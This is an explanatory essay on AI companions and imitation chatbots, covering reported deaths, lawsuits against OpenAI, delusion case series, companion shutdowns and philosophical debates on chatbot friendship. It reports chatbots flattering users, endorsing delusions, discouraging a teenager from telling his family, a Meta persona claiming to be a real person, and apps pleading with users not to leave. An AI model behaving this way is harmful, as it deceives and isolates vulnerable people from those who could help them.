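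Even an accurate imitation of someone's style doesn't show whose views it expresses. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona in 2025, an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey delivered a statement forgiving the man who had shot him dead. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written it because she didn't trust a language model to. She wrote what she was sure her more forgiving brother would have said, not what she would have said herself. The judge said he loved it. Wales may well have been right about her brother, but nobody could ask him, and the court heard the statement just before sentencing the man.

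Prior consent would help with privacy more than with accuracy. Someone who agrees to an imitation can't check what it will say after their death. Hatherley and colleagues note that the imitation may misrepresent even a person who consented, for instance because too little material survives.

Living people can be asked for consent before a chatbot imitates them. Delphi requires users to upload a photo of themselves holding an ID so that they can't make chatbots of other people, with exceptions for long-dead figures such as Abraham Lincoln. Under that rule, Ladjevardian would have needed his grandfather's participation to make the chatbot that inspired the company. For people with dementia, Manevich and Haber want consent from both the carer and the patient (or a valid representative), with regular checks as the illness progresses. The best time to ask patients is before they lose the ability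 to decide.

Colleague Skill is harder to control because it runs on the user's own computer. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the person copied take part voluntarily, and that anyone who publishes a skill confirm they have the right to do so. Neither measure stops somebody from copying an ex in private. The user already has the ex's messages on their phone, though she didn't send them to train a stand-in. Employees face a different problem, because their consent means little if they could lose their jobs for refusing.

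### Practising for the real conversation

An imitation can also lead someone to talk to the person it imitates. In an experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. An imitation might make the practice more realistic. Suppose a woman wants her brother to share the care of their mother. A generic chatbot can help her phrase the request, but one that imitates her brother can also give his usual excuses so that she can practise answering them.

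Comfort is the wrong aim for this kind of practice. Closure's personas apologise without being asked, so a user who practised on one would be poorly prepared for a brother who gets angry. Colleague Skill's correction step suits this purpose better, because the woman can tell the copy that her brother would never give in so easily. But she could also make the copy too hostile, lose her nerve and never call, or the rehearsal might go so well that she feels the matter is settled. Whether she calls him is therefore a better measure of success than how she feels after practising.

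Therapists have tried a more closely supervised version for conversations that would be dangerous or impossible in reality. In *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology*, women with post-traumatic stress after sexual violence spoke over Zoom to a deepfake of the perpetrator. A trained psychologist, who could judge each woman's reactions, supplied his words and voice, and the software moved his face to match. The women had weeks to prepare for the single 90-minute session and could stop it at any time. The session was meant to treat them, not to prepare them for a later meeting with the man.

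The woman with the brother probably doesn't need a psychologist, and she could rehearse the conversation with a friend who knows him. If she uses a chatbot, she can describe him from memory instead of uploading ten years of his messages, and delete the description afterwards. He still hasn't consented, but people have always practised in their heads for arguments with relatives. When she calls, he can correct anything she and the chatbot got wrong about him.

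## What serious harms have been reported, and how common are they?

In the most serious cases reported so far, people who talked to a chatbot never got a second opinion from another person, or got one too late. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from relatives, journalists and lawyers. Chat transcripts are unusually detailed evidence of what somebody said before a crisis, but one side's lawyers choose the excerpts that appear in a legal complaint, and their claims remain allegations until a court has tested them.

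### Telling the chatbot and not the family

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that Sophie had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found the conversations months later and described them in a New York Times essay. Sophie had prompted ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry, and it urged her to seek help from people. By Reiley's account, Sophie did tell her parents two months before her death that she was suicidal, but also told them not to worry.

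Reiley argues that the chatbot made it easier for her daughter, Sophie, to hide the worst from people who could have intervened, not that it killed her. A therapist who heard the same things might have pressed for a safety plan or a hospital stay, while Harry, the chatbot, could only recommend them. Without Harry, Sophie might have told someone everything, or she might have told nobody. She clearly had people to tell, though, so the chatbot wasn't simply making up for a lack of company.

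Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

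Adam's parents say he told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. They allege that ChatGPT urged him not to, and to let the chat be the first place where someone really saw him. If so, it discouraged him from alerting his family, which makes this the allegation most directly relevant to substitution. The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened.

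OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. These facts wouldn't refute the parents' account, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still discourage a boy from confiding in his family. They do make it harder to establish what would have happened without ChatGPT. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

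Austin Gordon died by suicide in October 2025, aged 40. He had used ChatGPT since early 2023, at first for silly stories and jokes to share with his girlfriend, Megan Jones. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, describes how its replies changed. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it he loved it, to see what would happen, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, after OpenAI had released the more effusive GPT-4o, the reply was "I love you too." He called the chatbot Juniper and it called him Seeker. It sometimes referred to itself as his "digital father".

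After breaking up with Jones, Gordon told ChatGPT that he was still in love with her. It agreed that trying to get back together was a bad idea for now and added, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise." A friend might have given the same advice about Jones, but could also have invited him out or noticed a change in him. Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026, alleging that the chatbot's flattery, humanlike manner and memory drew him into deeper intimacy with it. OpenAI called the situation tragic and said it was reviewing the filing.

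Cole describes friends and family who loved Gordon, and Jones remembers him putting his phone face down when he was with people. Like Sophie Rottenberg, he had people around him who didn't know how much he was confiding in software.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Adam Raine's parents and Austin Gordon's mother are among many people suing OpenAI. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California listed several suits for joint handling in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 suits in the coordinated group, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

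One of the newest lawsuits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed this suit and two others in October.

The lawsuits against OpenAI depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Makers of a defective product can be liable even if they were careful, whereas someone who sues over a service generally has to prove negligence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say that its emotional intimacy is a design choice and therefore a product defect. In a case against Character.AI over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead in 2025, but the parties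 agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the cause of his death undecided in court.

Even if the families win on this point, they still have to prove that the defect contributed to each death. As of 1 December 2026, those suing in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October, and that many of their claims resembled earlier ones against Meta over social media.

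### A persona that claimed to be real

Rottenberg and Gordon knew they were talking to software, but Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, seems to have believed he was talking to a real person. A stroke had left him with cognitive difficulties, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, which alarmed his wife because he no longer knew anyone there.

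The friend was "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious persona that Meta had put on Facebook Messenger. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the case in August 2025 and quoted messages in which the chatbot told Wongbandue that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the family called the police, who couldn't keep him at home. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

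The fall was an accident that could have happened on any trip, but he was making this one because a chatbot that claimed to be a real person had invited him. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, which evidently wasn't enough for a man with his impairment, particularly when the messages contradicted it. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people.

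Wongbandue's family did everything one would hope for from relatives, but it didn't help. In his case, the danger came more from trusting a persona over his family than from a lack of people to consult.

### A delusion, from beginning to end

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite good evidence against it. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who says he had no history of mental illness, developed one over a few weeks in May 2025. He told his story to NPR for *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

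Brooks had used ChatGPT for everyday questions, such as whether a food could kill his dog, for a couple of years before he asked it about the number pi. The discussion turned to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT replied that someone like him had "a unique perspective".

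The claims then grew, and ChatGPT told him his mathematics could break encryption. He came to believe that he had found a message from aliens and that his mathematics had made the chatbot sentient. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analysed his transcript for The New York Times, found that he had spent about 300 hours on these conversations in 21 days. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling the truth, and it kept reassuring him.

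Brooks warned government authorities in Canada and the United States about the threat to encryption. Nobody responded, and he became less certain. He then described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually answered that it wasn't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. Afterwards he had suicidal thoughts and felt deeply ashamed, and he is now in therapy. In November 2025 he joined the lawsuits against OpenAI, which called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

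Another chatbot, Gemini, gave the outside view that finally ended the user's belief in the discovery. Gemini could probably help partly because it hadn't taken part in the earlier conversation. A language model bases each reply on the text that came before, which for ChatGPT included weeks of excitement about the discovery. Opening a new chat might have had some of the same effect, although a user who has already decided what to believe can soon lead the new chat in the same direction.

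Another user, whom NPR calls James, spent $900 on computer equipment because he thought ChatGPT was sentient and wanted to free it from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not what he believed about it. James recognised himself within a few paragraphs of a newspaper article about Brooks. Both men now help run a support group called the Human Line, which has around 200 members. James values the disagreement and slow replies he gets there, because ChatGPT had been "such a frictionless environment".

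Relatives in the group describe the same process from the outside. Dex's marriage ended after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has learned that people in that state feel important and "intimately heard", and he wonders, "does that mean I wasn't providing that?"

In the worst case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he lived with, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid beliefs and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but isn't a finding that ChatGPT caused the killing.

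### What 185 reports have in common

The Human Line also collected accounts of harm through an online form. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 accounts described delusions. The most common theme, in 47 of these, was a belief that the AI was conscious. Half of the 102 accounts described the chatbot endorsing the beliefs.

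Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, but it applied to only 20% of the cases. Social isolation appeared in 57% of the reports, the breakdown of a relationship in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four reports described a death by suicide. These figures are weak evidence that chatbots isolate people, because the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, and reports of isolation were very unevenly spread between the two groups. Some of the people may also have been isolated before they started using the chatbot.

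The raters often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion, and their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Morrin and colleagues present the collection as an early warning that cannot show how common such harms are or what causes them. People filled in the form because they already believed a chatbot had done harm.

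Among the 86 reports with a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. This would be consistent with OpenAI's changes to its chatbot causing delusions, because in April it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic and expanded the chatbot's memory of past conversations. But OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, and the Human Line began collecting reports in August 2025, just as the story of Allan Brooks appeared in the press. People were probably most likely to report something that had happened recently.

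### What psychiatrists dispute about "AI psychosis"

Newspapers often call such cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. The reported cases mostly involve delusions alone, so some clinicians prefer "AI-associated delusions". *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) considers whether psychiatry should recognise a separate condition.

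They think a recognised condition would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and give researchers agreed criteria for counting cases. The illness may also be partly new. People have long had delusions about radios and computers, but a chatbot, unlike a radio, can help someone work out the details of a delusion. The closest precedent is folie à deux, in which two people who are close come to share a delusion, though a chatbot has no beliefs of its own to give up when someone separates the pair.

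Patients with long-standing psychotic disorders often lose interest in company. The people in the reported cases withdraw from others but engage intensely with the AI, which Au Yeung and colleagues describe as "redirected rather than diminished sociality". This would be a form of substitution if the pattern holds up, but the only evidence so far is press stories and individual case reports.

There are several objections to a new diagnosis. Psychiatrists already record stress, drugs or lack of sleep as possible triggers of an episode without creating a separate disorder for each, and could record chatbot use the same way. An existing diagnosis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, may fit some patients. The word "AI" in the name also suggests a cause that nobody has established, since someone already becoming ill may have drawn the chatbot into the illness. The popular label now also covers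 mania and emotional dependence, which may need different treatment.

The objection about cause seems the strongest, but a doctor can ask how late a patient stays up talking to a chatbot, and whether it has influenced any important decisions, without deciding whether it caused the illness. Evidence that chatbots can make delusions worse is somewhat better than evidence that they start them. In simulated conversations from 2025, every language model tested went along with delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Newer models may do better, and simulations can't show whether these responses would make a real person ill.

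### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

People can also suffer when a chatbot becomes unavailable. Soulmate, a companion app, gave users about a week's notice before it shut down in 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of them. Many described the loss as a death, and some meant this literally. Users often tried to recreate their companion on another app.

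In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app without warning, amid pressure from regulators. Users kept their companions, but many felt that theirs had become someone else, and they mourned. Replika later restored the feature for existing users.

The largest protest was over a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, and users who thought of the older model as a friend or partner objected so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which could be several hundred thousand people. Families in court blame GPT-4o's warmth for deaths, while other users grieved the loss of that warmth. Both reactions are understandable if the warmth made people attached, as the month-long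 trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests it can.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect across products. The researchers listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company changed, restricted or withdrew an AI companion, and analysed the 19 that had enough data. For these, they collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the products, written between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it. They used software to classify whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the emotional tone of grief.

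Their model first estimates how much distress one would have expected without the change, using the earlier trend and what was happening in three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. It then adds two terms:

log-odds of distress = expected level + *θ* + *ψ* × days since the change

Here *θ* is the immediate jump in distress and *ψ* is the change in its trend afterwards. For suicidal expression, *θ* averaged 0.109, which means the odds rose by 11.5% (*e*^0.109 ≈ 1.115). If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.11% would do so afterwards. This result is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. The odds of anxiety rose by 10% and those of stress by 6%, though the extra stress appeared to fade over the following days.

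The effects varied widely around the average. Some changes removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or a form of intimacy, while others only altered its quality or made access less convenient. The increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger after the first kind of change than after the second. The increase in loneliness was 49% larger where companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations, than where they did.

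These comparisons rest on 19 events, and Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had visibly upset users, which would tend to exaggerate the average. They also measured what communities posted rather than what happened to individuals, and a surge of posts may come from people who rarely post unless they are upset. Still, the finding about practical help is useful, because companies can't always avoid a change. In half of the 30 cases, safety or compliance with rules was at least part of the reason for the change, so a measure meant to protect some users may distress others.

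*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that some of this distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support rather than a sign of illness, and partly a matter of consumer protection. Someone who is sad for a week and then moves to another app has suffered a loss, but a very different one from that of the families who are suing.

### From percentages to people

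In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many show signs of serious trouble in a given week. By February 2026 the company was reporting 900 million weekly users, according to Morrin and colleagues. The last column shows the same percentages as numbers of people out of 900 million.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 900 million |
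|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The larger numbers are only projections. OpenAI has changed its models since, and the percentages may have gone up or down.

The row about attachment is the most relevant to substitution. OpenAI looked for signs that users relied on ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Its estimate is far below the 23% in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but that figure included people whose questionnaire answers had changed only slightly. OpenAI counted only signs that came up in conversation, so it would have missed a user who gave up her friends for ChatGPT and never mentioned it.

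These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults say they have seriously thought about suicide in the past year. If the same were true of 800 million users, 40 million would have such thoughts in a year. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and OpenAI counted signs of planning or intent, not all suicidal thoughts. But with so many users, even a chatbot that had no effect on anyone would receive many messages from people in crisis.

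Rare signs are also hard to count. Suppose 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software finds them all but wrongly flags 400 others. It would report 700 per million, the same as OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. More than half of those would be false alarms, even though the software was wrong about only 0.04% of users. Software that missed many real cases could just as easily produce an underestimate. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably, and nobody outside the company has validated them.

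Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

### Evidence of cause, and of rescue

Hospital records avoid some of the problems of reports from volunteers, because they aren't limited to people who chose to report a problem with a chatbot. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of psychiatric patients' records that found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist behind the analysis, thinks these cases are "the tip of the iceberg", because his team could find only chatbot use that doctors had written down. He advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (NR Times) notes that the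 study doesn't establish a direct causal link.

Headlines sometimes overstate the research. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, October 2026) covered a paper by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The headline said chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms", but the article said extensive use "can be linked to" severe outcomes, including self-harm and suicidal acts. The paper draws on existing research, so its evidence that chatbots cause harm can be no stronger than the studies it relies on. It also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

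News coverage is a poor guide to frequency as well. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a study of 71 news articles that covered just 36 mental health crises. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that severe outcomes were disproportionately common among the adolescents in these stories. This may be because teenagers are more vulnerable or because journalists are more likely to report a teenager's death.

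Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika. In the results, published in 2024, 30 students (3%) said without being asked about it that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Most of the students surveyed were lonely, so some may have had nobody else to talk to at that moment.

These accounts warrant the same caution as the accounts of harm. The thirty students can't know what they would have done without Replika, just as Reiley can't know whom Sophie would have told without Harry. People who had died or given up the app couldn't answer the survey. The 3% figure describes students who chose to use Replika, so it can't be extrapolated to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Together, the two sets of accounts make it plausible that chatbots help some people through a crisis and make it worse for others, but they don't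 show which group is larger.

In its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), the Virginia Division of Legislative Services similarly found "little scientific evidence" so far for causal connections that hold across a whole population. This reflects a lack of studies more than it indicates safety. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, and even the largest trials so far, with one or two thousand people, would be too small to detect an outcome that affects one user in 100,000.

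Hospitals could ask everyone with a first episode of psychosis how they had used chatbots in the months before, and ask similar people without psychosis the same questions, to see whether heavy use was more common among the patients. Researchers would need to establish that the heavy use began before the first symptoms, because people who are becoming ill often sleep badly and withdraw, which leaves more hours for a chatbot. They could also track new cases among former users of GPT-4o, which was retired in February 2026. If the model's readiness to agree with users was causing delusions, new cases should have become rarer after that date, unless those users switched to an equally agreeable chatbot.

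## If the user is content, is anything missing?

Most people who use AI companions never come close to a crisis, and many are pleased with them. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that people who used companion chatbots considered the relationship good for their social lives, while people who didn't use them expected it to be harmful. The users have first-hand experience, but if a chatbot makes them lose something they don't notice or have stopped wanting, asking them won't reveal it.

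Whether that can happen depends on what makes a life go well. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, considers three answers:

- **Being happy.** On this view, a contented user is missing nothing. But neither is a patient whose carers keep her in constant ecstasy on a morphine drip, and hardly anyone would call that good care.
- **Getting what one wants.** A user who wants somebody to care about him, and only feels as if somebody does, hasn't got what he wants. But people also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, so a man may stop wanting friends because he has none.
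- **Having certain goods**, such as health and friendship, that benefit people whatever they happen to feel or want. Sparrow prefers this view. His list includes recognition, which means that other people acknowledge someone as a particular person and a valued member of the community, and respect, which means that they give that person's aims the same weight as anyone else's.

The third view lets an outsider tell a contented man that his life is going badly, which is a reason for caution. Sparrow answers that people's lists of such goods overlap a great deal.

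Critics of AI companionship make four main arguments. Two of them, about reciprocity and deception, are weak if only happiness matters. The other two, about loneliness as a signal and about practice with people, should concern even someone who cares only about happiness, because if they are right, a user who is content now will have worse relationships later.

### Does a friend have to care back?

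It would be ridiculous to wish wine well, Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, observed. A person may hope that the wine keeps, but only in order to drink it. Friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. Applied to chatbots, the reasoning goes:

1. Two parties are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's sake, and both know it.
2. A chatbot doesn't care about anyone.
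3. So a chatbot is nobody's friend.

The first premise has wide support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, nearly every philosophical account requires friends to care about each other, so friendship, unlike love, can't be unrequited. James, who spent $900 trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, had what Aristotle would call goodwill rather than friendship, because it went in only one direction. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, reaches the same conclusion about existing social robots. She calls some relationships with them "quasi-friendships", which appear to be friendships but aren't.

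John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, questions how anyone could know that the second premise is true. We can't see into a human friend's mind either, he argues in an essay published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. Our evidence that a friend cares is that she consistently behaves as if she does. If a robot behaved that way just as consistently, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He thought the robots of the time weren't good enough at this. He also makes this case in a journal article, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

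In the prize-winning student essay *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Prvulovich (2025) replies that we have evidence besides behaviour. I know that I have feelings, and other people are creatures like me. I also know that a language model learned to predict the next piece of text. Theatre audiences similarly know that an actor is acting, so they don't believe he is really in love, however well he plays it. This is a good answer to Danaher. It makes it unlikely that a chatbot cares, but can't rule that out, since Prvulovich accepts that people and AI systems are both partly "black boxes".

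Even by Danaher's standard, current chatbots fall short, because they mostly talk. One of his conditions for the best kind of friendship is that friends spend time together in varied circumstances. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, gives the examples of somebody coming along to a doctor's appointment or stocking the refrigerator after a death. An AI agent might be able to order the groceries, but nobody would be giving up their free time to bring them.

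Danaher also argues that it doesn't matter much whether a robot can be a friend in the fullest sense. Aristotle distinguished friendships based on good character from those based on pleasure or usefulness, and Danaher thinks robots can provide the last two kinds. A tennis partner could lie about his job and family and still be enjoyable to play with. Aristotle would probably have disagreed, because he required mutual goodwill in all three kinds. But a chatbot can be pleasant and useful whether or not it counts as a friend. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 15% of companion users said their relationship with the chatbot was "more complicated" than whether it was a friend.

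The reciprocity argument implies that a person whose only company is a chatbot lacks something, even if he is happy. It doesn't give a person with several close friends a reason to stop using one.

### Comfort and false belief

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, wrote about robots that might keep older people company, but their reasoning applies equally to chatbots:

1. A robot can't care about anybody.
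2. Most people who feel that a robot cares for them feel this because they believe, consciously or not, that it does.
3. People want somebody to care for them, and don't just want to believe that somebody does.
4. So the robot doesn't give them what they want, and anyone who provides it for this purpose deceives and harms them.

In support of the third premise, Sparrow and Sparrow cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people wouldn't exchange their real lives for it, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. Sparrow and Sparrow add that people have a duty to see the world as it is. In an earlier paper, *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow called this a "weak" duty that people owe to themselves, and few would blame a lonely man for neglecting it. Turkle similarly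 objects that a chatbot offers only "pretend empathy" and that the conversation is "one-on-none".

But many users know what they are talking to. A man in his 40s who created an AI girlfriend called Eri with ChatGPT told Fair Observer (*Ceci N'Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real*, 2026) that she was "not real in a human sense" but that his feelings were real. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) formed deep attachments to Replika or ChatGPT while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue that such people are taking part in an elaborate make-believe, which can include imagining what the AI does when they aren't looking. On this account, if the man asks Eri about her day, he knows what she is and is playing along.

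This reply doesn't apply to everyone. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 36% of companion users agreed, strongly or somewhat, that AI cares about their well-being. Some may have meant only that its makers designed it to be considerate, but others presumably meant it literally.

Knowing that something is make-believe may not be enough protection either. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* discusses the comparison with fiction alongside critics' fears that users who respond to a chatbot as if it were a person become vulnerable to dependency and exploitation. Unlike novels, chatbots can react when someone is about to leave, and several companion apps have answered a goodbye with a plea to stay.

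Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated the user who isn't deceived. In a footnote, they compare that user's pleasure to that of an interesting view from a window, which is better than no view but a poor substitute for human contact. The experiments with Jessie fit this comparison well, since the relief didn't depend on a false belief but was short-lived.

The deception argument is most convincing when a company lets its chatbot lie. Thongbue Wongbandue hadn't agreed to any make-believe when Meta's chatbot told him it was real.

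### If loneliness is a signal

The psychologist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger and thirst, which drive people to get what they lack. Paul Bloom, also a psychologist, took up this idea in a 2025 New Yorker essay, where he defended AI companions for some people and worried about them for others. A chatbot can ease loneliness without bringing its user any closer to another person. Suppose a man hasn't spoken to his brother for a year and would call him only if he had a miserable weekend. If a chatbot makes the weekend tolerable, he may not call, and the brothers remain estranged.

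The weakest step is the assumption that a person who feels less lonely will make less effort. Cacioppo's own work gives a reason to doubt this, since he and his colleagues argued that people who stay lonely for a long time become quick to expect rejection, which makes them guarded and harder to befriend. More loneliness might only make such people withdraw more, and some relief could help.

The trials of Replika and Sam don't suggest that using a chatbot for a few weeks stops the signal either, but neither trial lasted long enough to show what happens over years.

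One user interviewed by Fair Observer said that, thanks to his AI companion, he no longer needs "much from other people" but can "finally be there for them". The first part sounds like a dulled desire for company, and the second suggests that he has become more sociable.

Loneliness is useful when it pushes people to seek company, but some people have no company to find. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia whose family doesn't visit. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, however often they repeated the same story, and Bloom asks, "What could be better?"

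In some cases, a better product is missing. People with the fewest alternatives have to make do with whatever companies sell. Fair Observer interviewed a 43-year-old man with disabilities, little money and few social contacts, who wanted an artificial friend. He set the relationship to "platonic friend", but the chatbots kept making romantic advances, and he ended up feeling lonelier.

### Learning to get along with people

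Friends disagree, get bored, and want to talk about their own problems. Bloom thinks people benefit from this friction, because those who see things differently force them to grow. Laid out as an argument, the worry is:

1. People learn patience and compromise from others who disagree with them and have needs of their own.
2. Chatbots usually agree and don't need anything.
3. So someone who spends time with a chatbot instead of with people gets less practice, and may become worse at dealing with them or never learn how.

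Many users would accept the second premise. More than a third of those surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center said their chatbot agreed with them too much. Developers could make chatbots argue more, but they can't easily give them needs. Sparrow and Sparrow note that friends, and even pets, are absorbing partly because they make inconvenient demands. They see a dilemma for designers, because a companion that its owner can switch off makes no real demands, but one that the owner can't switch off loses much of its appeal.

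Turkle and Bloom worry most about the young. An adult who reads "I'll always be on your side" from a chatbot can compare it with what people have done for her. Children have less to compare it with, and Turkle argues that they may learn from the chatbot what to expect of a friend.

Chatbots can also provide practice. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) recommends them to people with social anxiety, autism or communication difficulties as a safe place to rehearse conversations. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) argues that robots can't be friends in Aristotle's highest sense, but that children can still exercise virtues with them. For example, a boy who waits for a slow robot to finish is being patient, even though the robot doesn't mind either way.

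There is little direct evidence on whether months with an agreeable companion make people better or worse at living with others. Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations and the small trial of Noora with autistic adults support the case for practice, but neither tested this.

Perhaps the closest evidence of harm comes from experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025. Adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After a single conversation, those who got a flattering chatbot were surer that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who got a less flattering one. Some Replika users have also told researchers that their human friends now seem less empathetic, but that study was small and couldn't establish the cause.

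The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a longitudinal study of adolescents in which the share showing signs of reliance on AI companions rose from 17% to 24%. The increase doesn't show whether those teenagers had become less patient with their classmates, and no study seems to have followed children long enough to find out.

### A widower, a schoolgirl and a founder

A chatbot isn't a friend by Aristotle's definition, but a widower who can't leave his flat and has no visitors isn't giving up a friend to talk to it. If he knows that it is software, his comfort doesn't rest on a false belief. He has also had a lifetime of practice with difficult people. But he still has nobody who needs him. A chatbot can ask for his advice, but it is no worse off if he doesn't give any.

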